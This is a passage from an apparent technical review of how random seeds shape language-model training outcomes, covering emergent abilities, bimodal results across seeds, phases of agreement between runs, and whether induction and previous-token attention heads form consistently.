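Zhao, Qin and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the grammar study, used this kind of clustering to reinterpret a dispute about model size. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called some abilities emergent, meaning that small models perform at chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the examples. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps might come from how researchers score the answers.

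Suppose a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right with probability $q$, independently of the others, so that it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{40}$. If $q$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 as models grow, the error rate per digit falls tenfold each time, but the share of fully correct answers goes from 1.5% to 67% to 96%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism. A hidden score $z_s = a\log s + b$ rises smoothly with model size $s$, but the result of a benchmark that only records whether $z_s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ jumps from 0 to 1.

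Some of the jumps remain under other metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and C-Eval, a similar test. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three measures improved markedly only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

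There is also disagreement about what counts as a jump. One common score divides the total gain across model sizes by the typical gain from one size to the next:

$$B = \frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

where $y_i$ is the performance of the $i$-th model and performance rises with size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points and the median step 10, so $B$ is 8.5. This falls short of the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues set for emergence, although the last step is a jump by any ordinary standard.

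Both sides usually look at one model of each size, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue that this is the problem. Suppose that a run either learns a task or fails, and that the probability of learning it is 0.2 for a small model, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see one of eight patterns:

| Small | Medium | Large | Probability | Shape of the curve |
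|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | succeeds | 0.32 | one clean jump |
| fails | succeeds | succeeds | 0.32 | one clean jump |
| fails | succeeds | fails | 0.08 | rises, then falls |
| succeeds | fails | succeeds | 0.08 | falls, then rises |
| succeeds | fails | fails | 0.02 | falls |
| succeeds | succeeds | fails | 0.02 | falls |
| fails | fails | fails | 0.08 | flat |
| succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 0.08 | flat |

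The curve shows one clean jump in 64% of cases, falls somewhere in 20%, and is flat in 16%. None of these curves resembles the steady rise from 0.2 to 0.8 that produced them. Two laboratories could also disagree about where the ability emerges because they used different seeds and saw the jump at different model sizes.

### Addition and counting

To find out whether real outcomes behave like this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on addition and counting. They then tested the models on problems longer than any in training, which a model could solve only if it had learned a general procedure. For addition, the models wrote the digits in reverse order, with extra tokens that helped them match up the positions. The researchers trained models of each size with 200 seeds. One series of models had six layers and varied in width, the number of values a layer uses to represent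 each token. The other had a fixed width and between 1 and 12 layers.

The counting models received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write out the sequence from one to the other. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 250 seeds per size and tested them on sequences of length 60. Single-layer models had near-perfect accuracy at length 30, a length covered in training, but none managed length 60 at any width. With two layers, about three-quarters of the runs succeeded and the rest failed. The failing group disappeared in the widest and deepest counting models. On the addition task, some runs still failed at the largest sizes.

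Zhao, Qin and colleagues distinguish two model sizes. The first is the minimum capacity for a task, where a group of successful runs first appears, sometimes abruptly. The second is the size at which most runs succeed, which may be considerably larger. Between these sizes, the architecture can represent a solution, but training usually does not produce one. A researcher with one run per size will probably miss the ability in this range and overestimate how large a model needs to be. But the gap is not always visible. In the counting models of fixed width, the share of successful runs rose from zero with one layer to a clear majority with two.

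These results used exact-match accuracy, the kind of metric that Schaeffer and colleagues blame for false jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with continuous metrics. One is the average, over all test sequences $X$, of the lowest probability that model $f$ gives to any correct token:

$$\mathrm{minprob}(f,X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ \min_{i}\ p_f(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

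Another metric measures error using the highest loss on any token in the same way. It uses the worst token because mistakes are rare, and a single bad digit would barely affect the average loss over a long answer. Neither metric has a threshold that could split similar models into two groups, yet the groups remained. They were distinct for addition but more blurred for counting, where the failing runs had a wide range of errors.

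An earlier version of the work, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade's *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2024), found that extra layers mainly made success more likely, while extra width mainly improved the runs that succeeded. In the later counting results, width also affected how often runs succeeded. As the models became wider, their average accuracy first fell and then recovered. Runs with at least 50% accuracy kept improving throughout, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding. Someone looking only at the average might have concluded that wider models count less accurately.

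### Exam questions and grammar

The next experiment used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues reset the top layers of trained models to random values, then trained the models again on text that included MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds for each data mixture with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but only 20 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model because of the cost.

To check that the groups were not just bumps in a histogram, they applied Hartigan's dip test. If $F(x)$ is the share of runs that score at most $x$, the dip is its distance from the closest distribution $G$ that has a single peak:

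$$D = \min_{G\ \mathrm{unimodal}}\ \max_x\ |F(x) - G(x)|$$

The dip statistic is close to zero for a large sample from a distribution with one peak. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the runs have one score and the other half have another. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the dip in the smaller model's loss on the test answers was too large to plausibly be due to chance (p < 0.001).

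With 5% MMLU questions, the loss separated groups of weak models that had similar accuracy. This is strong evidence that the choice of metric doesn't fully explain the clusters. If it did, a continuous metric like loss should have smoothed them out, but it revealed more of them.

For the grammar task, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 80 seeds per setting for 600,000 steps, twice as long as in the earlier study. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, the average score rose from near zero to about 80%, but the runs split into two groups, one at 0% and the other at 80% to 100%. The groups were distinct here even without removing unstable runs, perhaps because the longer training gave more runs time to settle. Small networks trained on modular addition can also learn different algorithms depending on the seed.

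The grammar results also show that larger models do not always agree more. When 90% of the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, the three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%, because these models applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The extra capacity let the models follow a rule consistently, but they did not all follow the same one. Some runs learned the linear rule even when all the copied statements favoured the hierarchical one. Zhao, Qin and colleagues suggest that the statements may not have been diverse enough, which fits what Qin and colleagues found about sentence structures.

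### Noise from finite test sets

Sceptics can reply that much of the reported difference between seeds comes from the tests themselves. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 copies of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. The copies' test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and some pairs differed by more than a point. Jordan then split the test images in half. Copies that were truly better should have done well on both halves, but the quarter of copies that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points.

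The mistakes behaved almost like independent coin flips. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. If mistakes on different images are unrelated, the variance of accuracy on $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimates from the small excess that the true differences in quality have a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

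This is a good reason to ignore small gaps between seeds on ordinary benchmarks, but it does not explain runs that score 0% and 100% on the same test. The addition test had 64,000 problems, so sampling noise would have a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points. Jordan also found exceptions. In 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each BERT model, the estimated true standard deviation on one task was 2.08 points for the larger model and 0.21 for the smaller one. True differences between image classifiers were also several times larger on sketches than on photographs like the ones they were trained on.

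D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern. The spread between their ResNet-50 copies was about what randomly distributed errors would produce on ordinary photographs, but clearly larger on ObjectNet. Both studies suggest that seeds matter little for typical inputs and more for unusual ones.

Jordan also found that classifiers trained for only 4 passes through the data had true differences of about 0.5 points, compared with 0.03 after 64 passes. Seeds may therefore differ more partway through training than at the end. This is only suggestive, because the short runs were complete training runs rather than checkpoints from the long ones.

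### Models pretrained from scratch

The Qwen experiment is imperfect evidence about pretraining because all its runs started with the same trained lower layers, which could make them more alike than independent runs would be. Resetting the upper layers could also make the runs less alike, if some recover from the damage and others do not. The addition, counting and grammar models started from scratch, but they were small and trained on artificial data.

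Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the PolyPythias, which have ten training runs per model size. One of their tests gives a model a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, which the model must supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, depending on their seed. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, but at different training steps. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

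In the run that Baherwani and colleagues plot, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. A continuous measure therefore shows the change too, though the checkpoints are too far apart to show how sudden it was. Unlike the other experiments, this one shows that the timing of a particular ability can vary between seeds even when every run eventually acquires it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues compared models at the end of training, and two runs with different final abilities could still have passed through the same early stages.

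The main results, however, rest on single prompts. Baherwani and colleagues chose this method because a model may solve different examples of one task at different times. When they tested the 410-million-parameter models on several examples of the copying task, only seven of the ten runs solved them all. An ability that appears in every run on one prompt may therefore be less consistent across runs on another, and the time at which it appears may apply only to that prompt.

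### Pretraining loss and larger models

Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that pretraining loss across the 80 seeds of the smaller Qwen model had a smooth, nearly symmetric distribution with one peak. This counts against the idea that whole training runs turn out either well or badly, but it is compatible with bimodal results on particular tasks, because the loss averages over all tokens. Suppose that a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3. The overall loss then falls by only 0.0003, far less than it moved when Liu, Zheng and colleagues changed only the seed, so the loss curve would not reveal a failure to learn the skill.

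A stronger objection is that larger models often succeed more consistently, as they did in counting and in the Pythia repetition test. The seed may matter mainly for models that are barely large enough for a task, in which case results from small models exaggerate the variation in large ones. But some larger models still vary. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, an image classifier larger than ResNet-50 that had already been trained on about 300 million images. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on photographs with altered contrast, but its accuracy on them varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

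The size at which results become reliable also depends on the task. The widest counting models no longer had a group of runs that failed, while the largest addition models still did. A model could therefore be large enough to learn one skill with almost any seed and still need a lucky seed for a harder one. A single small pilot run would then be a poor guide to whether a larger model will have a particular ability.

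## The view that stages recur while details differ

On the intermediate view, every run goes through the same stages in the same order, but the seed affects what the model learns within them. This view can reconcile the evidence for a common path with the evidence for varied outcomes. The main evidence for it comes from Fehlauer and colleagues, who measured how closely models with different seeds agree at each point in training. Agreement rose and then fell, and in the larger models it later recovered, while all the models kept getting better at predicting text.

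### Four phases of agreement

Fehlauer and colleagues call their measure convergence. For a context $s_{<t}$, it is the negative expected KL divergence between the predictions of two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that share a recipe but not a seed:

$$\mathrm{conv}(s_{<t}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

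The average over contexts is 0 when two models' predictions are identical and becomes more negative as the predictions differ more. The formula doesn't use the correct next token, so the models can score 0 even when both are wrong.

Fehlauer and colleagues applied this measure to PolyPythias models of all five sizes, using five of the ten seeds and contexts covering 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set. They found four phases:

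| Phase | Steps | Agreement between seeds | What happens at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Barely changes | Predictions stay close to uniform |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | Predictions move towards word frequencies |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | Models start to use context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models, levels off in the smallest | In-context learning improves |

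Little happens in the first 16 steps because the learning rate is still tiny. By step 256 the models have learned the token frequencies, which are the same for every seed, and they make nearly the same predictions because they largely ignore context. They then begin to use context, at first differently in each run.

The change at step 2,000 coincides with a rise in in-context learning. Fehlauer and colleagues measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text when it sees the previous 400 tokens instead of the previous 50. Such a rise usually accompanies the formation of induction heads, and the researchers suggest that these heads may stabilise training. This is plausible because an induction head copies from the preceding text, which is the same for every seed. But they did not disable the heads to see whether the models would still reconverge.

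The phases differ greatly in length, and the first three are over after 1.4% of the run. The analysis uses checkpoints spaced at roughly doubling intervals, so each boundary could be off by a factor of nearly two.

Other tests and models show a similar pattern. BLiMP is a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when they compared how the models divided probability between the two sentences in each pair. The MultiBERTs also diverged and then slowly reconverged in the part of training that their checkpoints cover. In the GPT-2 runs of Chang and colleagues, the dip in correlation between seeds ended as the models approached 5-gram predictions, and the correlation then rose for the rest of training.

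### Improving while growing apart

It may seem odd that models can move apart while they all approach the same target. Suppose that only two words can follow a certain context, and that their true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Two untrained models, A and B, both predict (0.5, 0.5). Later, A predicts (0.95, 0.05) and B predicts (0.7, 0.3). The divergence of A from the truth is then

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.95} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

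(a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). The same calculation gives the other values:

| KL divergence, in nats | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and A | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Truth and B | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.20 |

A model's expected loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus its divergence from that distribution, so both models have improved. (KL divergence is not symmetric. With A and B exchanged, the last value is 0.32.)

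The models agreed at the start because they were wrong in the same way. Later, A became slightly too confident and B stayed too cautious. If further training brings their probabilities for the first word to 0.91 and 0.88, the divergence between them falls below 0.01 nats. Two models that both match the true probabilities must also match each other, so models trained from different seeds will reconverge if they can get close enough to those probabilities.

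### Small models and rare words

In the smallest Pythia models, agreement between seeds levels off after step 2,000, and the models end training about as far apart as they began. Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution. One possible reason is that a small model cannot predict every context well, and models trained from different seeds may make different errors.

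However, Michaelov and colleagues found that small models continue to rely on word frequency more than large ones do. That reliance by itself should make small models trained from different seeds agree, so their disagreement presumably comes from what they learn beyond word frequency.

Agreement between seeds also depends on the kind of word. After step 256, agreement on frequent tokens stays fairly high, while predictions for rare ones diverge sharply. Agreement ends up higher for function words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns, adjectives and verbs. In the 410-million-parameter models, agreement on nouns was no higher at the end of training than at initialization. It was better on verbs, especially base forms and the past tense. Word endings such as "ptions" had some of the best agreement, with a divergence of 0.01, while "LEY" was among the worst, at 2.87.

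Rare words probably converge slowly because they contribute little to the average loss, so training does little to correct errors on them. For content words, many choices are often reasonable. Hundreds of nouns could follow "she bought a", whereas "depends" is nearly always followed by "on". But the number of choices cannot be the whole explanation, because agreement between seeds did not fall steadily as tokens became harder to predict. It was high for tokens that the finished model predicted very easily, but above about 1 bit of surprisal it was similar for harder and easier tokens.

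Function words may also converge better simply because they are common. Fehlauer and colleagues report that a regression including both frequency and part of speech supports their main results. But Chang and colleagues, who studied one million tokens, found that function words tended to have more variable learning curves across runs after controlling for frequency and other features. The evidence is therefore stronger for an effect of frequency than for a separate effect of word type.

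The small test set is a particular problem for rare words. Fehlauer and colleagues say in the main text that they counted frequencies in the Pile's validation set, but in an appendix they describe counting them in the evaluation sample. In a sample of 4,662 tokens, even a fairly common word may occur only once. But Chang and colleagues found that frequent tokens vary less between runs, so the overall pattern is probably not an accident of this sample.

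### Agreement on single answers

Van der Wal and colleagues found similar changes when they compared the PolyPythias models' answers to multiple-choice science questions. They compared each run with the standard run of the same size at the same checkpoint. Cohen's kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until training ended. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, two runs would give the same answer to about 78% of the questions at the peak and about 63% at the end.

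Accuracy has only just started to rise at the early peak, so the peak does not mean that the models have all learned the same facts. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that all the models initially give the same wrong default answer. This makes sense if they still rely mainly on word frequency, because they would then tend to give whichever option contains the most common words. One could test this by checking whether a simple word-frequency model gives the same answers.

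Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions start to diverge at step 256, well before kappa peaks. Kappa can still rise after that because it changes only when a model's most probable answer changes. A model that raises the probability of that answer from 0.4 to 0.7 still gives the same answer. The runs may therefore share a default answer for some time after their probabilities begin to differ.

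Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each run with its own final checkpoint. Kappa for this comparison stayed at about 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then rose until the end of training, while agreement between seeds did not rise. The runs were settling on final answers that differed between seeds. This is some of the clearest evidence for the intermediate view.

A kappa of 0.5 is still considerable agreement. If two runs each answered half the questions correctly, independently of each other, and chose randomly among the wrong options on the rest, they would give the same answer only a third of the time, for a kappa of 0.11.

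Stereotyping may also develop similarly across runs while differing in detail. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested all ten 410-million-parameter runs on pairs of sentences and counted how often the models preferred the stereotyped one. Bias followed a similar course across the runs, rising early and then remaining fairly stable. On the CrowS-Pairs test, final scores varied between seeds by 3.94 percentage points overall, but by 19.44 points on sentences about physical appearance.

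The larger difference is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The physical-appearance category has only 72 pairs, so the whole range across seeds amounts to a difference of 14 pairs. The ranking of the seeds also changed during training, and the least biased seeds on CrowS-Pairs were not the least biased on a second test. Much of the variation may therefore be noise, as van der Wal and colleagues suspected of their own gender-bias results.

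### Stages inside the network

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages in how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, whereas the studies above all compare what models predict. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and estimated its local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, throughout training. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of a minimum. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. A low coefficient means that many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

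Hoogland and colleagues placed a boundary between stages wherever the smoothed curve of the coefficient became flat. In their main run, the model learned common word pairs until step 900 and longer n-grams until step 6,500. By about step 17,000 it had formed heads that attend to the previous token, and then induction heads. They found the same four stages in all five seeds. The rest of training was a single stage in two seeds but more than one stage in the other three.

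An automatic rule is a good safeguard against finding stages just because one expects them, but the result still depends on the amount of smoothing and other settings. The late differences may not be real, because the estimates become noisy towards the end of training. Hoogland and colleagues also examined in detail what the model was learning in only one run. The other seeds show that the stage boundaries recur, which is weaker evidence that the same abilities develop between those boundaries. The timing of some components does seem to recur in another model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads emerge at roughly similar checkpoints in each seed of the smallest Pythia model.

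Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of the same 3-million-parameter model. For each token in its context, they estimated how changes to each of the 16 attention heads affect its prediction. They drew maps that place tokens with similar estimates close together. The maps had much the same layout in all four seeds. Word endings, numbers and repeated phrases each occupied similar regions, even though the heads responsible for repeated phrases were in different positions in the model.

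In every seed, a group of spaces and line breaks eventually formed a separate "fin" on the map. In two seeds, some of these tokens broke away from the main body during training, but in the other two they did not. Judging by these maps, the same structure can develop in different ways. Wang and colleagues did not investigate why.

### Warm-up and longer training

The learning-rate warm-up that concerns Fehlauer and colleagues covers almost exactly the first three phases and ends as reconvergence starts, so the induction heads may have less to do with reconvergence than the timing suggests. The three smallest models, however, have identical learning rates but different levels of agreement between seeds, so the learning rate is not the only influence on how much seeds agree. The phases might still begin at different steps with a different warm-up.

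Work on larger models raises the same problem. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively use. If $p_i$ is the share of their variance along the $i$-th principal direction, this number is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The number is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variance, and 1 when one direction has all of it. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo 2, another open model family, the number fell during warm-up, then grew, and later shrank again. The models' match with n-gram statistics peaked near the end of the growth phase.

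This suggests that the broad stages also occur in large models, but one run per size is not enough to tell whether the details differ between seeds. The number of stages is also uncertain. The OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, showed further growth and shrinkage later in training. The Pythia runs are far shorter, so they may end before such changes occur.

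### What would refute the view

The view that stages recur while details differ makes specific predictions, although a vaguer expectation of some similarities and some differences could easily fit any result. For example, it predicts that agreement between seeds should fall at a particular stage even though every run is improving. A strict common path gives no reason to expect this fall, and if runs were simply draws from a varied distribution, there would be no reason for it to happen at a similar point in models of different sizes.

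If this view is right, new runs should also differ in the same places as earlier ones. Chang and colleagues scored each token by how much its learning curve varied between runs. Scores calculated from different groups of three runs correlated at 0.80, although the groups overlapped because there were only five runs in total. Predicting which tokens will vary is much harder without training several models. Word frequency explains 19.5% of the variance in these scores, and adding five other text features raises this only to 28%.

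Learning curves for the same token are usually very similar across runs, which defenders of a common path can cite as evidence, but the curves record only the probability of the token that actually came next. If two models give three possible words probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and the first word is correct, their surprisal is identical even though the KL divergence between them is 0.22 nats. Chang and colleagues' curves therefore cannot rule out the differences that Fehlauer and colleagues found.

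A run that trained normally would count strongly against the view if it learned to use long contexts before word frequencies, or if it learned to use context without first resembling runs from other seeds. Qin and colleagues' small transformers are a less clear case, because some learned one grammatical rule while others learned a competing one. Calling the choice of rule a "detail" would make this result consistent with the view, but almost any difference could then be called a detail. Researchers need to decide what counts as a stage before they compare runs, as Hoogland and colleagues did with their rule for boundaries.

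The view could also be true only of small models. If agreement keeps improving with size, very large models might have almost no differences between seeds, which would favour a common path. The existing data are not enough to tell. At 410 million parameters, van der Wal and colleagues identify one of the five seeds studied by Fehlauer and colleagues as an outlier, and that seed is in four of the ten possible pairs. Typical runs of that size may therefore agree more closely than the average across pairs.

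## Whether the same attention heads form at the same time in different runs

Two runs can go through the same stages in their predictions and still compute those predictions with different parts. Researchers have looked for shared parts mainly among attention heads, because a head's attention pattern is a table over pairs of tokens, which they can compare directly between networks. There is good evidence on whether a given kind of head forms in every run, coarser evidence on when and in which layer it forms, and little evidence on whether it does the same job in each run.

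### How an induction head works

At each position $i$, an attention head scores every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by comparing a query vector from $i$ with a key vector from $j$. It turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to position $i$. Induction requires two attention heads in different layers. Suppose "Mrs Dalloway" occupies positions 7 and 8 of a text, and "Mrs" appears again at position 50.

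1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 8, it adds the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at position 50 depends on the current token, "Mrs", and its keys depend on what the previous-token head added. Position 8 is the best match, so most of the attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies the token at position 8, which makes "Dalloway" a more probable next token.

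This works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test for it with random tokens, where memorised phrases are no help. They show the model a random sequence of $n$ tokens twice and compute a prefix-matching score for each head:

$$PS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

This is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also requires an induction head to raise the score of the token it attends to.

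### The original claim of a shared transition

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. During the same period, these models became much better at using context. The gap between their loss on the 50th token of a text and their lower loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. One-layer models, which have no earlier layer for a previous-token head, showed neither change.

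No scheduled change in the learning rate or warm-up occurred in this window, which is evidence against the training schedule having caused the transition. Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that a single head could use the previous token along with the current one. One-layer models then did improve at using context, and deeper models improved earlier than before.

This was good evidence that transformers of many designs go through the same transition, but much weaker evidence about seeds, because the 34 models differed in size, design and training data. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, and they acknowledge that two changes are more likely to seem simultaneous when checkpoints are so far apart.

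### When the heads form

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained two-layer GPT-2 models with 50 million parameters on 1 billion tokens. They ran three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length (the number of tokens in a training sequence). They counted induction heads as formed at the first bend in the curve of the highest prefix-matching score. Induction heads formed in all 18 runs, and at nearly the same point in training across the three seeds of each combination.

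The training settings made far more difference than the seed. With $B$ sequences in a batch and $C$ tokens in a sequence, induction heads formed after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

steps. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives step 2,800, or 46 million tokens. For Pythia's much larger batches it gives step 390, or about 820 million tokens. (Adding model size did not significantly improve the prediction.) The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens was therefore probably a result of the settings that Olsson and colleagues used.

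The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely agreement between seeds can be measured. Aoyama and colleagues saved checkpoints every 10 million tokens up to 100 million tokens, and every 100 million after that. With their largest batches, the formula puts the transition at around 400 million tokens, where the checkpoints are too far apart to clearly show differences of tens of millions of tokens between seeds.

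Whether induction heads form seems to depend mostly on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again. No induction heads formed when the same token followed only 10% of the time, however often the first token recurred. When the same token followed more often, the heads formed in most settings. Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition, which may be why every seed forms these heads. The seed could still determine whether they form when repetition is barely sufficient, but this experiment couldn't test that because it had only one run per setting.

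Sean Trott studied the other half of the circuit, the previous-token head, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Trott used nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each head, Trott calculated the average attention from a token to the one before it in sentences from ten English stories, then recorded the highest value in each model at each checkpoint. This maximum rose sharply around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, consistently across seeds. The trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes.

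These correlations are weak evidence about exact timing. Trott used 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps, when almost nothing has happened. Suppose two runs both have a value of 0.05 at the first 11 checkpoints and 0.8 at the last four, but at the checkpoint in between, one has reached 0.5 and the other only 0.3. Their correlation is still 0.99. The highest value can also belong to different heads at different checkpoints, so the curve does not follow one head.

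In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott searched all 154 checkpoints for the nine extra seeds of the smallest model, looking for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "She liked the marinated lamb". In every seed, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. There are no checkpoints between those steps, so the timing is known to agree only to within a factor of two.

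Heads could form at nearly the same time in every run even if the abilities that depend on them appear at more varied times. In the same model suite, Baherwani and colleagues found that the ability to complete a repeated string of numbers appeared at different steps in different seeds. However, a model gives the right answer only once the copied token outranks every alternative. In a run that Aoyama and colleagues plot, accuracy on repeated sequences rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score.

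### Which layer they form in

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, like a neuron's, so there is no reason to expect head 6 in one run to match head 6 in another. The layer does matter, because a head can use only what earlier layers have computed. Wang and colleagues list the heads of the induction circuit in four seeds of their two-layer model, which has eight heads per layer, numbered from 0 to 7:

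| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

In this small sample, all four seeds have the complete circuit, but two have one previous-token head and one induction head, while the other two have two of each. The table cannot show whether induction heads form in the same layer across seeds, because in a two-layer model they have to be in the second. The four seeds look more alike in Wang and colleagues' maps of tokens, although the seeds reached the stage boundaries at slightly different steps.

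In deeper models, the layer where a head forms can vary more between seeds. In Trott's data, the strongest previous-token head of the 14-million-parameter model was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Rivière and Trott found the same division for their disambiguation heads, with about half of the nine seeds in each group.

The two results are probably not independent, because both studies may well have found the same heads in the same nine models. In the test sentences, the word that settled the meaning always came immediately before the ambiguous one, so any previous-token head would attend to it. When Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb" in the standard 14-million-parameter run, the head that had attended most strongly to "friendly" attended to "of" instead.

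Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, made a much larger comparison, with 50 seeds for each design of two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each 12-layer design. They took head $i$ in run $m$ and searched the same layer of run $n$ for the head $j$ with the most similar attention patterns $A$ over a set $P$ of 100 prompts:

$$s_i^{(m,n)} = \max_j \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\big(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

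Bali and colleagues then averaged this similarity over the other runs. In one eight-layer model, the layer average fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. When they allowed matches from any layer, most still came from a similar depth, although heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers. This fits the division between layers 3 and 4 in the smallest Pythia model.

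The drop in similarity between runs in the middle layers may partly result from the matching method, which allows several heads in one run to match the same head in another. This makes it easy to find a good match for a head with a common pattern. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers closely resemble one another, whereas those in the middle are more distinctive. A middle-layer head therefore has fewer similar candidates even if the two runs are equally alike at every depth.

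The optimizer also affects how well heads match across seeds. When Bali and colleagues replaced Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, similarity rose clearly in the deeper models and their perplexity hardly changed. They also report that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, is more consistent across seeds than the heads. But they used a different similarity measure for it, so the two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable.

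Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found one head that was extremely selective for the previous token in each of three models. The head was in layer 6 of a 12-layer GPT-2 model, layer 3 of the 12-layer Pythia with 160 million parameters, and layer 5 of the 24-layer Pythia with 410 million (counting layers from zero). This suggests one strong head of this kind is common. But Xu had only one run of each model, and the three differ in size or training data, so the difference in layers may not be due to the seed.

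### Whether matching heads do the same job

Trott distinguishes five ways components of two models can correspond: they can perform the same function, develop at the same time, occupy the same position, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. Trott considers only the first essential for calling two circuits the same. It is also the hardest to establish, because an attention pattern shows which tokens a head takes information from but not how its output affects the prediction.

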